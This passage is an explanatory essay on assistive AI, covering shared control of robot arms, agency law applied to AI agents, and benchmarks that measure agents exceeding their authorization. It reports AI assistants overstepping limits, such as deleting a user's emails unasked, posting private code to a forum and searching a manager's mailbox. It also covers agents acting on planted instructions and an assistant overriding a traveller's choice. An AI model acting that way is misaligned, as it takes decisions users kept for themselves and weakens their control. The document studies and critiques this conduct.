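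These results favour advice partly because the simulated people followed the same two-step model that the assistant used to interpret them, and usually rejected bad suggestions. Real people may accept a bad suggestion because it is stated confidently. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases to weaken that person's control.

### Combining two sets of commands

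Advice is less useful when the person knows what to do but has trouble doing it. Some people with limited arm movement use a robot arm attached to their wheelchair, usually controlled with the wheelchair's joystick. The joystick has two axes, but the robot's hand can move and turn in six ways, so they have to keep switching modes. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cites an expert user who said it could take up to 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to the mouth.

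In *shared control*, the person and the assistant steer together. The most common method is *blending*:

u = (1 − α)·u_person + α·u_assistant.

Here u is the velocity of the arm and α is the assistant's share of control. The assistant predicts the most likely goal and steers towards it, and α rises as the assistant becomes more confident in its prediction. Engineers have used the same method to steer wheelchairs.

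Suppose the two cups stand 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, and the user wants the left one. She first pushes the joystick straight ahead, which is equally sensible for either cup, so the assistant gives each a probability of 50%. If α is the difference between the two probabilities, then α is zero and she gets no help. When she steers left and the probability of the left cup reaches 75%, α becomes 0.5.

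*Hindsight optimization* can help her from the start. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) have the assistant choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals, which is nearly the rule that Fern and colleagues used for suggesting folders. The name comes from the assumption that the assistant will know the true goal immediately after its next move. This assumption makes the calculation fast enough to repeat 50 times a second, but the assistant therefore never makes a move just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user steers all the time and reveals her goal anyway.

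If the goal is to minimize the time needed to reach the cup, the assistant's best move is the average of the directions to the two cups, weighted by their probabilities. The table shows what each method adds to the user's command, where 1 is full speed.

| Position of the hand | Probability of the left cup | Blending adds | Hindsight optimization adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | Nothing | 0.8 forward |
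| At the start | 75% | 0.3 left, 0.4 forward | 0.3 left, 0.8 forward |
| Directly between the cups | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Directly between the cups | 75% | 0.5 left | 0.5 left |

The assistant moves the hand sideways by the same amount under both methods. Only its forward movement differs. Moving forward is useful for either cup, so hindsight optimization provides that movement in full, however uncertain the assistant is. Once the hand is between the cups, no movement helps with both, and the two methods add the same amount. However, blending also reduces the user's own command as α rises, while Javdani and colleagues add the assistant's movement to her full command.

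Blending can also turn two good plans into a bad one. If a bottle is in front of the hand, and the user steers left around it while the assistant steers right, an equal blend moves the hand straight into the bottle. An assistant that evaluates the combined movement could avoid this, but only if it penalizes collisions, which the versions tested by Javdani and colleagues did not.

### Speed and the feeling of control

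Javdani and colleagues compared the two methods with ten people who had experience in robotics. Each used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimization they were faster and moved the joysticks less, but they felt less in control. They also leaned towards blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), where 4 meant no preference. With so few people, that preference could be due to chance. One participant admitted being faster with hindsight optimization but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

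The joystick recordings may explain the disagreement. Some people who liked hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the task and only corrected its direction. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, as if they would have approached the object differently.

A later study, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), used a harder task. 23 able-bodied people had to position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a robot arm and a two-axis joystick. Each participant tried direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and a fully autonomous robot, which chose a bite by itself.

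Blending helped only 31% of the time and started only once its confidence was high enough, after an average of 29.4 seconds. By then the user had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down, which was the same for all three bites. Hindsight optimization helped with that turn from the beginning. It was faster and succeeded more often than either blending or direct control. Eight of the 22 participants in the analysis never had to switch modes with it. This time participants ranked it above blending, though they still felt less in control.

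The fully autonomous robot was the fastest, but it often picked the wrong bite, and participants tended to rank direct control above it. This is weak evidence about takeovers in general, because the robot chose bites without inferring which one the person wanted.

In the same paper, Javdani and colleagues tested hindsight optimization on a gift-wrapping task in which a person tied ribbons while a robot stamped the boxes. People spent less time waiting and collided less with the robot than when it predicted a single goal before acting. But the robot did not always finish sooner, because a robot that has settled on one goal can use a more efficient motion planner.

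### Studies with disabled users

Able-bodied participants don't need a robotic arm to eat, so their preferences may not predict those of people who would use one every day. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, trained ten people with spinal cord injuries for three weeks on a wheelchair-mounted arm that they controlled either manually or in a supervised autonomous mode. According to Javdani and colleagues, users preferred to have more control, and the two modes took about the same time. Giving up control therefore saved them little time.

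Users had much more to gain from assistance in the study by Styler and colleagues. Ten power-wheelchair users at a sports event for veterans used a robot arm to pour popcorn kernels into a jug and put the lid on. In one version, they steered the arm near an object, then touched a circle on a screen, and the arm did the delicate part by itself. In the other, they did everything with the joystick.

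| Measure | With autonomous actions | Joystick only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the whole task | 328 seconds | 940 seconds |
| Average number of mode switches | 17 | 165 |
| Participants who grasped the lid at the first attempt | 90% | 30% |

The joystick version was also more mentally demanding, but seven of the ten preferred it. They mentioned independence and a feeling of accomplishment. The other three preferred a third version, in which they could ask for help at any point. A researcher sitting beside them openly stood in for the software and moved the arm when asked. Nobody preferred the version in the first column, although everyone had a good impression of the arm's autonomous movements.

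Several features of the study may have favoured the joystick. Participants always used it second, after they had learned the task. They were novices at a competitive event, and they had better use of their arms than most people who own a robot arm. Styler and colleagues also cite earlier research in which owners liked autonomous functions for repetitive tasks, so someone who makes popcorn every day might care less about doing it herself.

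Independence can also mean not having to rely on other people. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, seven of the people interviewed expected a home robot to give them more freedom because they would no longer have to wait for carers or relatives. A robot that does the whole task could provide this kind of independence, but would not provide the sense of accomplishment that the veterans valued.

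### When people adapt to the assistance

Most shared-control systems infer the goal by assuming that the user steers as she would without help. As a precaution, Javdani and colleagues' system uses only the joystick commands as evidence and ignores the arm's actual movement. Otherwise the assistant could move the arm towards the left cup, treat that movement as a sign that the user wanted it, and become more and more confident because of its own behaviour.

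This precaution doesn't help if the assistance changes the commands a person gives. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, looked for such changes in a computer game in which 24 people steered a ball to pop bubbles. In one round the players controlled the ball directly, in another they shared control equally with an assistant, and in a third the assistant did all the steering and used their key presses only to guess their target.

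With more assistance, players popped more bubbles but also played differently. When control was split equally, many aimed roughly at a cluster and left the precise movements to the assistant. When the assistant did all the steering, ten of the 24 players said they pressed keys more or less at random, compared with one under direct control. The assistant still treated those key presses as evidence of which bubble the player wanted.

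In their second experiment, Aronson and Short had 30 people use a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of candy while an assistant steered the arm towards points where there was no cup. When the person and the assistant shared control equally, participants succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts, and 23 of the 30 succeeded at least once. The participants who had done worst then received 80% of the control and a slower arm, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The five who had done best received 20% of the control and a faster arm, and still succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts.

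Some participants looked for a position where their input balanced the assistant's, and lowered the arm from there. Others first moved the joystick just to see how the arm would respond. Neither kind of command points towards the person's goal. The tasks were simple, and participants could often watch others before their turn, so people may not adapt as well to a more complicated system.

This can mislead an assistant in the example of the two cups. Suppose a sugar bowl is in line with the cups, to the left of the left cup. The assistant gives a probability of 80% to the right cup and 10% to each of the other objects, so it pulls the arm to the right. But the user wants the left cup and has the hand directly above it, so she has to push left to keep it there.

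The assistant assumes that she steers as if she had no help, so it interprets her push as an attempt to move left, away from both cups and towards the sugar. Suppose she can push in four directions or not at all, each push moves the hand one unit nearer to or further from the objects in the row, and β is 1. Two joystick readings then raise the probability that she wants the sugar bowl from 10% to 80%. The probability that she wants the left cup, where she is holding the hand, falls to 9%.

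The assistant could avoid this mistake by considering her command along with its own pull, since the two combined keep the hand above the left cup. But it would also need to know how well she understands the assistance. A new user might push left because she actually wants the sugar.

In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) argue for modeling both the user and the assistant as decision-makers, because if the assistant is the only one, the model treats the user's reactions as part of the environment and the assistant can't adapt to her strategy. Their more general model is a game in which each player has only partial information. Solving it in full is computationally infeasible, so practical systems have to simplify it. Hindsight optimization does so by assuming that the user follows a fixed rule, an assumption that Aronson and Short's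 participants violated.

### Should confidence set the assistant's share?

Making α depend on confidence keeps an assistant that has no idea what the user wants from pulling the arm far in the wrong direction. But confidence in the goal is a poor guide to how much help the user needs. In the feeding study, users got no help from blending while they struggled to turn the fork, but got it when they were close to the food and could manage better by themselves. Some found this more frustrating than useful.

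High confidence doesn't guarantee good steering either. The robot's camera sometimes slightly misjudged the position of a bite, so the robot could be right about which bite the user wanted and still miss it. The user could see the error and tried to correct it, but hindsight optimization kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the system detect this kind of struggle and reduce its assistance.

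The measure of confidence may be crude as well. The blending system in both of Javdani and colleagues' robot-arm studies used

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D is 20 cm and the user passes 4 cm from the right cup on her way to the left one, the system's confidence rises to 80%, even though her goal has not changed.

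The popcorn study is a more direct test because participants told the assistant what to do by touching the screen, so it did not have to infer the goal. Most still wanted to use the joystick rather than let the assistant do the delicate work, even though the assistant was faster and more reliable. This suggests that certainty about the goal is not enough to justify giving the assistant control.

The assistant's confidence about the user's goal should therefore limit how much control it takes, but other factors matter too. If the likely goals have the same first steps, the assistant can do more of the work even while it is uncertain. It should do less, even when it is certain, if the user is managing well or wants to do the task herself. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Javaremi and Argall (2020) tested possible measures of how well users were steering, to look for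 signs that they needed help. The participants were eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without.

Users can also set the division of control themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how a robot arm shared control with them, and all arrived at a setting. This avoids the need for a formula describing what each person values, but one setting may not suit the same person every day. Some veterans who preferred a joystick said they would want the arm to take over when they were ill or tired.

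## Whether the assistant is permitted to act

In the popcorn study, a user who touched a circle on the screen both told the robot arm what she wanted and permitted one particular movement. An assistant that works with email or files seldom gets such exact permission. It usually gets a sentence or two of instructions and access to an account where it could do far more than they mention.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker called Emily who asks her assistant to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The assistant gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. Emily checks the mailbox at once and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted messages were promotions. She has lost nothing she needed, but the assistant did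 something she had not asked it to do.

### Scope, ability and harm

Emily's assistant went outside its authorization scope, the set of actions she had permitted. Access to her mailbox let it delete her messages but didn't give it permission to do so. She could also permit something the assistant can't do, such as emptying an old account whose password she has forgotten.

An action can be out of scope even if it does no harm. Emily had kept the decision about each message for herself, and the assistant made it for her. She now has to check what else it may have changed, and her employer may hold her responsible for whatever it did in her name. An assistant can also do harm while staying within its scope. If Emily says "delete all the promotions" and one contains a voucher she meant to use, she loses the voucher even though the assistant did what she told it to do.

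The assistant had inferred her goal correctly, since she would probably have deleted the promotions herself. Her past deletions might make it 99% likely that she wants such messages gone, but they are little evidence of whether she has permitted the assistant to delete them. Permission depends mainly on what she told it, and she asked only for suggestions.

If S is the set of permitted actions, the assistant should choose

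a\* = argmax over a in S of E[U(a)].

Suppose a list of suggestions is worth 2 to Emily, and deleting the messages straight away is worth 3 because it saves her some clicks. Deleting is not in S, so the assistant should give her the list, even if it estimates that deleting is worth 300.

### Inferring what someone has permitted

Emily didn't list the permitted actions, and few people do, so the assistant has to infer what it may do as well as what she wants. Lawyers have long dealt with the same problem between people. To them, an *agent* is a person who acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains several relevant sections of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the main American summary of the rules.

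Under section 8.09, an agent has a duty to act only within her actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. Under section 2.01, she has actual authority for an action if she reasonably believes, in line with what the principal has communicated to her, that he wants her to take it. Permission therefore depends partly on a reasonable inference about the principal's wishes, which must rest on what he has communicated. An agent does not have authority just because she has worked out that he would be pleased.

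Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a text for law students, explains that Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone who agrees to drive a parcel across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf without being told to. An agent sent to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a contract for them, but may not accept a clause waiving the principal's right to a trial over bullying he suffered at school. A court reached a similar result when a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. Much the same question could arise if an assistant books a flight and the airline's website includes unrelated terms for it to accept.

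By this standard, Emily's assistant was permitted to read her messages, because it had to read them to make suggestions. It did not need to delete any, and a reasonable person would not have taken a request for suggestions as permission to do so. Deleting messages might have been permitted if the assistant knew that Emily habitually said "suggest" when she meant "go ahead", because Section 2.02 gives priority to the meaning the agent knows the principal attaches to the words.

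Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose Emily lets her assistant archive a newsletter without asking, and the assistant later learns that she has started a project that depends on it. The permission may have lapsed even though she never withdrew it. Under section 3.10, she can also withdraw permission at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect once the assistant has notice of it.

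In *Defining agency and its scope*, Deborah DeMott (2015), who was the Restatement's Reporter, draws a distinction that matters for assistants with good models of their users. She describes an agent as an extension of the principal, who has to interpret instructions as she reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time she acts. Some other people with legal duties of loyalty, such as trustees, are substitutes who use their own judgment about someone's best interests. The robot in the simulations by Milli and colleagues behaved more like a substitute, because it refused an order when it expected to serve the human better by doing something else. An agent who suspects that an order is a slip can usually ask about it.

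### Where the legal comparison breaks down

The law's idea of a reasonable person is harder to apply to software. A human assistant knows from experience in offices that "suggest" normally means "don't do it yet". A language model has learned a great deal about offices from text, but it may lack information about the customs of the particular office where it is used, and it is unclear how much of this information a court or an engineer should expect it to have. The Restatement also defines an agent as a person who agrees to act, and a program is not legally a person. The Restatement's rules can therefore serve as a standard for an assistant's conduct, but they don't settle who is liable when the assistant fails to meet it.

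In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, when it has to report back or get the user's consent, or whether it may hand part of the work to another agent. Kolt finds agency law and the economic theory of delegation useful for describing such problems. Like a human agent, the AI agent may know things the user doesn't, has discretion over how to proceed, and ought to serve the user's interests rather than someone else's.

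The comparison is weaker for controlling the agent. Employers rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these might not work for AI agents, because they make decisions that people cannot interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. A manager could not read twenty thousand emails that an assistant sent in one morning, and a program has no salary or career to lose. Kolt concludes that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, also thinks that agency law falls short for AI agents, but wants lawyers to adapt its tools rather than abandon them.

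### How often assistants exceed their scope

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, AuthorizationBench, measures whether assistants keep to their scope when nothing forces them to. The researchers drew on online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers to collect 44 real cases in which an AI agent had gone beyond its instructions. They turned the cases into test tasks and varied the setting, stakes and source of pressure, which gave 286 tasks in ten areas such as travel, finance and healthcare.

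Each task has an *authorization contract*, which consists of the user's instruction, the results that count as finishing the job, and the actions that go beyond the instruction. In one task, a programmer asks for help with a compilation error and lets the assistant consult a forum. In one run, the assistant completed the task by finding the right fix, but it exceeded the task's scope by posting some of the programmer's sensitive code on the forum from the programmer's own account.

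The assistant could complete every task within scope, but no technical barrier stopped it from exceeding that scope. A language model played the user and replied only when the assistant contacted it. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. They ran every task once in each of the 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs.

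The assistants acted outside their scope in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst. It was almost the same among completed runs, at 19.1%, so finishing the job did not indicate that an assistant had kept to its instructions. The table shows how the rate varied with other conditions.

| Condition | Runs outside scope |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
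| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Out-of-scope action does direct harm | 17.9% |
| Out-of-scope action does no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| Malicious injection | 17.6% |
| Assistant asked the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Assistant did not ask before finishing | 21.6% |

The overall rates for low and high reasoning effort were nearly equal, but individual models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning might help an assistant notice a limit or find a justification for exceeding it, and these results don't show which happened.

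The figures on harm come from 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the out-of-scope action directly harmed someone's safety or privacy. The difference in results could be chance, so there is no clear evidence that the assistants were more careful when the action was directly harmful. More than a third of all the out-of-scope runs came from tasks in which the action did no direct harm, so a test that looked only for harm would have missed them.

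Another 87 pairs compared ordinary pressure with malicious injection. Ordinary pressure includes a vague instruction, an old instruction that no longer applies, and a proper procedure that takes longer than a shortcut. In a malicious injection, a third party plants text that tells the assistant to do something out of scope or misrepresents what the user has permitted. The assistants were more likely to go wrong under ordinary pressure, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This may be because developers train models to distrust planted instructions, whereas a vague request from the real user contains nothing suspicious.

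Assistants that asked the user something before finishing went outside their scope less often, with every model and harness. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, their odds of doing so were 40% lower. This association may not be causal, because assistants may be more likely to ask in tasks where the limit is easy to see, and they would probably do better in those tasks anyway. The simulated user also made asking unusually effective. It compared each message with a list of actions it should refuse and objected even if the assistant mentioned one only in passing, whereas a busy person might well approve the same message.

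The assistant also has to ask before it acts. It contacted the user in 313 of the out-of-scope runs, but in 214 of these it did so only after its first out-of-scope action.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. This claim goes further than their evidence, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already gone wrong and put the assistant under pressure in each. The cases also came from public sources in English, which may overrepresent the failures that people like to share. The runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they provide little evidence about an assistant that works for days.

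In other ways the figure may be too low. It counts only the out-of-scope actions listed in each task's contract, so it would miss anything else the assistant did without the user's permission. A single run also understates the risk of repeated use. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, the assistant acted out of scope at least once in 24.3% of the combinations of task and configuration.

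Another language model judged the runs. A human checked 100 of them and agreed with its decisions about scope in 97. In one of the disputed runs, the user had asked the assistant to send the dates of her shows to a booking agent, and the assistant also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human thought this went too far, but the model classified the extra details as useful context. Two people could easily disagree in the same way, so even careful measurements of scope will be uncertain in some borderline cases.

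### Whether the assistants needed to go further

An assistant that exceeds its instructions might have an excuse if it could not do the job otherwise, since agency law covers acts necessary for the principal's purpose. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on tasks they could complete without exceeding their scope. Each of the 648 tasks in their Authorization Drift Benchmark has a permitted route to the goal that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut outside the assistant's scope.

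Suppose an assistant has to draft a follow-up email and can write it from the contact's record, which it already has. If it also looks through private customer histories and a manager's mailbox for extra material without anyone telling it to, Cao and colleagues call this *authorization drift*. They distinguish drift in the data the assistant looks at, the tools it uses, the task it takes on, and how long it keeps going.

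They tested 13 models. The table gives results for six of them when they used tools directly, without an additional planning framework.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
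| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more. Ministral-3-14B completed fewer tasks overall than the Qwen and Claude models, but it completed the most tasks without drifting. Llama-4-Maverick rarely drifted, but it also rarely finished a task, and an assistant that gets stuck early has few chances to overstep. A framework that separates planning from execution cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift from 61% to 8%, but it also cut the success rate among runs without drift from 94% to 23%.

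Zhang and colleagues found no such relation between completing tasks and exceeding scope. But three of their four models completed about 95% of the tasks, so completion rates varied little and a relation would have been hard to detect.

To find out whether the permitted routes worked, Cao and colleagues looked at four attempts by each of eight models. On 86% of the 644 tasks they could analyse, at least one attempt succeeded without drifting. On 54 of the other 89 tasks, no attempt succeeded, and on the remaining 35, every successful attempt included some drift. So drift may have been unavoidable on a few tasks, but not on most.

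A person who examined 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 14. The sample was small, and the test was strict because it also required every step on the route to be necessary. Still, the result suggests that some permitted routes were harder to follow than the designers intended.

Nobody could defend the search of the manager's mailbox as necessary for the email or for most tasks like it. Anyone defending it would have to argue that it was incidental to drafting an email, as buying petrol is incidental to a long drive, and few managers would agree.

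Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and its drift rates are weak evidence of how often drift happens in ordinary use. They revised draft tasks in which fewer than two of eight trial runs had drifted, deliberately looking for temptations that worked. One of the two models in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest drift rate of all. The designers also decided what counted as out of scope, partly from unwritten professional norms, and some users would decide differently.

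### From a plan to an action

Both benchmarks relied on the assistant to respect its limits. Engineers can also separate an assistant's proposed plan from the permission to carry it out.

The timing of this step matters. Suppose a user tells a voice assistant to send the contract to Anna, pauses, and then says, "Sorry, I meant Hannah." An assistant that treats the pause as the end of the request may already have sent the email. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the point where a provisional interpretation starts to have consequences the *commitment boundary*. The assistant crosses it when it stores its guess about the user's words or intention, builds a plan on that guess, or turns it into a request that is ready to run. Until then, it can still revise the guess. A pause may show that the user has stopped speaking, but the assistant needs better evidence before it crosses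 the boundary.

Xu and colleagues treat authorization as a further check that determines which of the assistant's valid plans go ahead. After running a plan, the assistant still has to find out whether it had the intended effect, repair what went wrong and tell the user. For example, after calling the email program, it has to confirm that Hannah has the contract.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the permission check to a separate program. A robot's planner proposes an action, and the program compares it with written rules before the robot may move. The program then monitors the action and can stop the robot or hand control to a person. In 1,000 simulated trials, this arrangement stopped 96.2% of unauthorized actions, but other methods that checked actions in advance did equally well. Continued monitoring helped when conditions changed during an action.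 The robot carried on unsafely in all of these cases without oversight, and in 22.2% of them with the separate program. Nobody has yet shown the same results with a physical robot.

Separation helps because the reasoning that favors an action no longer decides whether the action is allowed. If Emily's assistant concludes that she would love a clean inbox, a separate check can still block the deletion. But the check needs a rule, and Emily gave her instruction in ordinary language, so a person or program has to translate "suggest" into "read the messages but don't change anything". The mail program can then give the assistant read-only access until she approves the list.

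Read-only access would have saved Emily's promotions, but the assistant could still have read a confidential thread unrelated to her request, because the mail program treats all reading alike. This gap is serious because looking at more data than the task required was the most common kind of drift for every model that Cao and colleagues tested.

### The burden of confirmation

If no rule settles whether the assistant may act, it can ask the user for permission. Each request takes some of her attention, and after approving fifty harmless actions in a row, she may approve the next one without reading it.

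Suppose an assistant takes 200 actions a day, two of which are outside its scope. If it asks the user about all 200, she approves most of them out of habit and catches half of the bad ones, or one a day. If a program instead picks out 20 actions for her to check, including on average 90% of the bad ones, she reads them carefully because there are so few and catches 95% of the bad ones among them. She then stops about 1.7 bad actions a day (2 × 0.9 × 0.95) while answering a tenth as many questions. These numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on how well the program chooses. If it picked out only half of the bad actions, she would stop 0.95 a day, slightly fewer than if the assistant had asked about everything.

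Human agents don't ask about everything either. DeMott explains that principals usually consent to an agent's dealings by expressing in advance what they want, rather than by approving each transaction. Emily could tell her assistant once that it may delete any promotion more than a month old and must ask about everything else. But consent given in advance can bind a principal to a deal they would no longer choose. It may also remain in place after it has served its purpose, and an expired instruction that still seems to apply was one of the pressures in Zhang and colleagues' tasks. Standing permission is therefore safest for actions that are common, narrow in scope and easy to reverse, and it should be reviewed from time to time.

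The law is stricter when an agent wants consent to something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as using the principal's property for her own purposes. Under section 8.06, the principal must agree to a specific act, or to a specified type of act that he could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The agent must also tell him the facts that would affect his decision. This would also be a good standard for an assistant's requests. If Emily's assistant asks, "Shall I tidy your inbox?" and she says yes, it's unclear what she has agreed to. If it asks, "Shall I permanently delete these 14 promotions?" and shows her the list, she can answer in a few seconds and know what she is agreeing to.

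## Who should decide the goal and who should decide the action

When Emily approves the deletion of 14 promotions, she decides both what her assistant should achieve and how. People often divide these decisions, as when a taxi passenger chooses the destination and the driver chooses the route. *Authority over the goal* is the right to state, confirm or correct the result the assistant aims for. *Authority over the action* is the right to decide what the assistant does, and to stop it.

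Suppose a traveller in Atlanta tells her assistant, "Get me to San Francisco by noon on Friday for under $400, as cheaply as you can." The cheapest ticket costs $210 and includes a night in the Dallas airport. A direct flight on Friday morning costs $340. The right choice depends on who has authority over the goal and who has authority over the action.

| Who decides | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
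| The traveller decides the goal and the action | Shows her both tickets and waits |
| The traveller sets the goal and the assistant chooses the means | Books the $210 ticket, which fits her instruction best |
| The assistant may act on its own view of her interests | Books the $340 ticket, because it thinks a night in an airport would be bad for her |
| Social roles and institutions limit them both | Tells her about the night before it books, as a competent travel agent would, and keeps to the law and her employer's travel rules |

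### A night in the airport

The traveller has a strong claim to make both decisions. She will either pay the extra $130 or spend the night on a bench, and she keeps control even if the assistant has misunderstood her. Some people also want to do a task themselves, as most of the veterans with the robot arm did. But a trip involves dozens of small choices, and someone who has to approve them all soon starts approving them without reading them.

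If the assistant chooses the means, the user can focus on the result. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system that coordinates several AI agents in this way. In this system, a goal is a state that should hold, such as having a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400, and tasks are actions that may bring it about, such as searching, applying a coupon and paying. Users can edit the system's list of goals before any agent starts work, and the interface hides individual steps unless they ask to see them. The system also flags conflicts between goals, such as a flight that clashes with an evening show. Zhou has not yet tested the system with users.

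To check progress, the system calculates

score = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints),

where λ sets how much the soft constraints count. Suppose the traveller's hard constraints are arriving by noon and paying less than $400, her only soft constraint is paying less than $250, and λ is 0.5. The direct flight scores 1 and the ticket with the night in the airport scores 1.5. The score ignores where she sleeps because nobody entered a constraint about it.

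The route looks like a means because she asked only to be in San Francisco, but she would experience the night in Dallas as much as the arrival. The cheap ticket achieves the goal of arriving, though probably not the goal of arriving rested. Whether something counts as a goal or a means therefore depends on how the goal is described, and people rarely describe their goals in full.

A more useful test is whether she would care which option the assistant picked. The assistant can decide which website to search first, because she probably doesn't mind. Whether to spend a night in the airport should be her choice, even though it concerns the route, because she probably cares about it. But applying this test requires the assistant to estimate what matters to her, so authority over the means always brings some influence over the goal. When it is unsure, it can tell her in one sentence that the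 cheaper ticket saves $130 and involves a night in the airport. If she is asleep and the fare expires at midnight, it could reserve a ticket that she can cancel for free, provided she has permitted reservations.

### Deciding for someone's own good

The argument for letting the assistant book the direct flight anyway is that people sometimes ask for things they would not want if they knew more. The traveller may not have noticed that the stop in Dallas lasts eleven hours, and an assistant that looked after her interests would spare her the surprise.

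But the assistant could just tell her about the eleven hours. She may still want the cheap ticket, perhaps because she has slept in airports before and needs the $130 for rent. If the assistant then books the direct flight, it replaces her informed judgment with its own. She would also have trouble correcting it, since it could dismiss her objection as another mistake.

Acting on someone's interests is much easier to defend when nobody can ask her. If she has collapsed, the assistant should call an ambulance.

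### Preferences as a standard

An assistant could satisfy all of a person's preferences without letting her decide anything. Researchers often judge assistants by preferences alone. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, observes that most widely deployed systems are built on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on the subject and found that most used preferences as a stand-in for values without defining values.

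In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise this standard but accept it for narrow tasks such as travel planning. People booking a trip can usually say how much comfort they would give up to save money, so a single reward function describes their preferences well enough. The standard fails for an assistant that helps someone with many parts of her life over several years, because her preferences may be incomplete, depend on other people's, or change without becoming better or worse informed.

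An assistant could satisfy the preferences a person would have if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It works for a traveller who has overlooked a detail of her trip, but not for someone who takes up a new way of life, because her old and new preferences may both be well informed.

Another response is to give the assistant a different reward function for each context, such as the instruction it is currently following. Its total reward is then

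U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + …,

where s is the state of the world and c is the context. Suppose it earns 10 points for booking a flight and 4 for helping with a difficult career decision. It gains 6 points whenever it persuades her to ask about flights instead of her career. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that compares outcomes only within the same sequence of contexts. It would still look for the best flight, but it would have no preference about what she asked for. They say that it remains unclear how to build such a system at scale.

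Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging a general assistant by the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It respects her values and lets them develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse a request to harm someone. They point out that much training from human feedback already works this way. The people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, which can differ from whether they would want it for themselves. In the flight example, a judge who doesn't know what this traveller prefers can still say that a good assistant would mention the night in Dallas.

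On this account, an assistant has to learn both what each user prefers and how to help someone with those preferences. These two tasks correspond to inference and action, and the standard for choosing an action doesn't come from the user's past behaviour.

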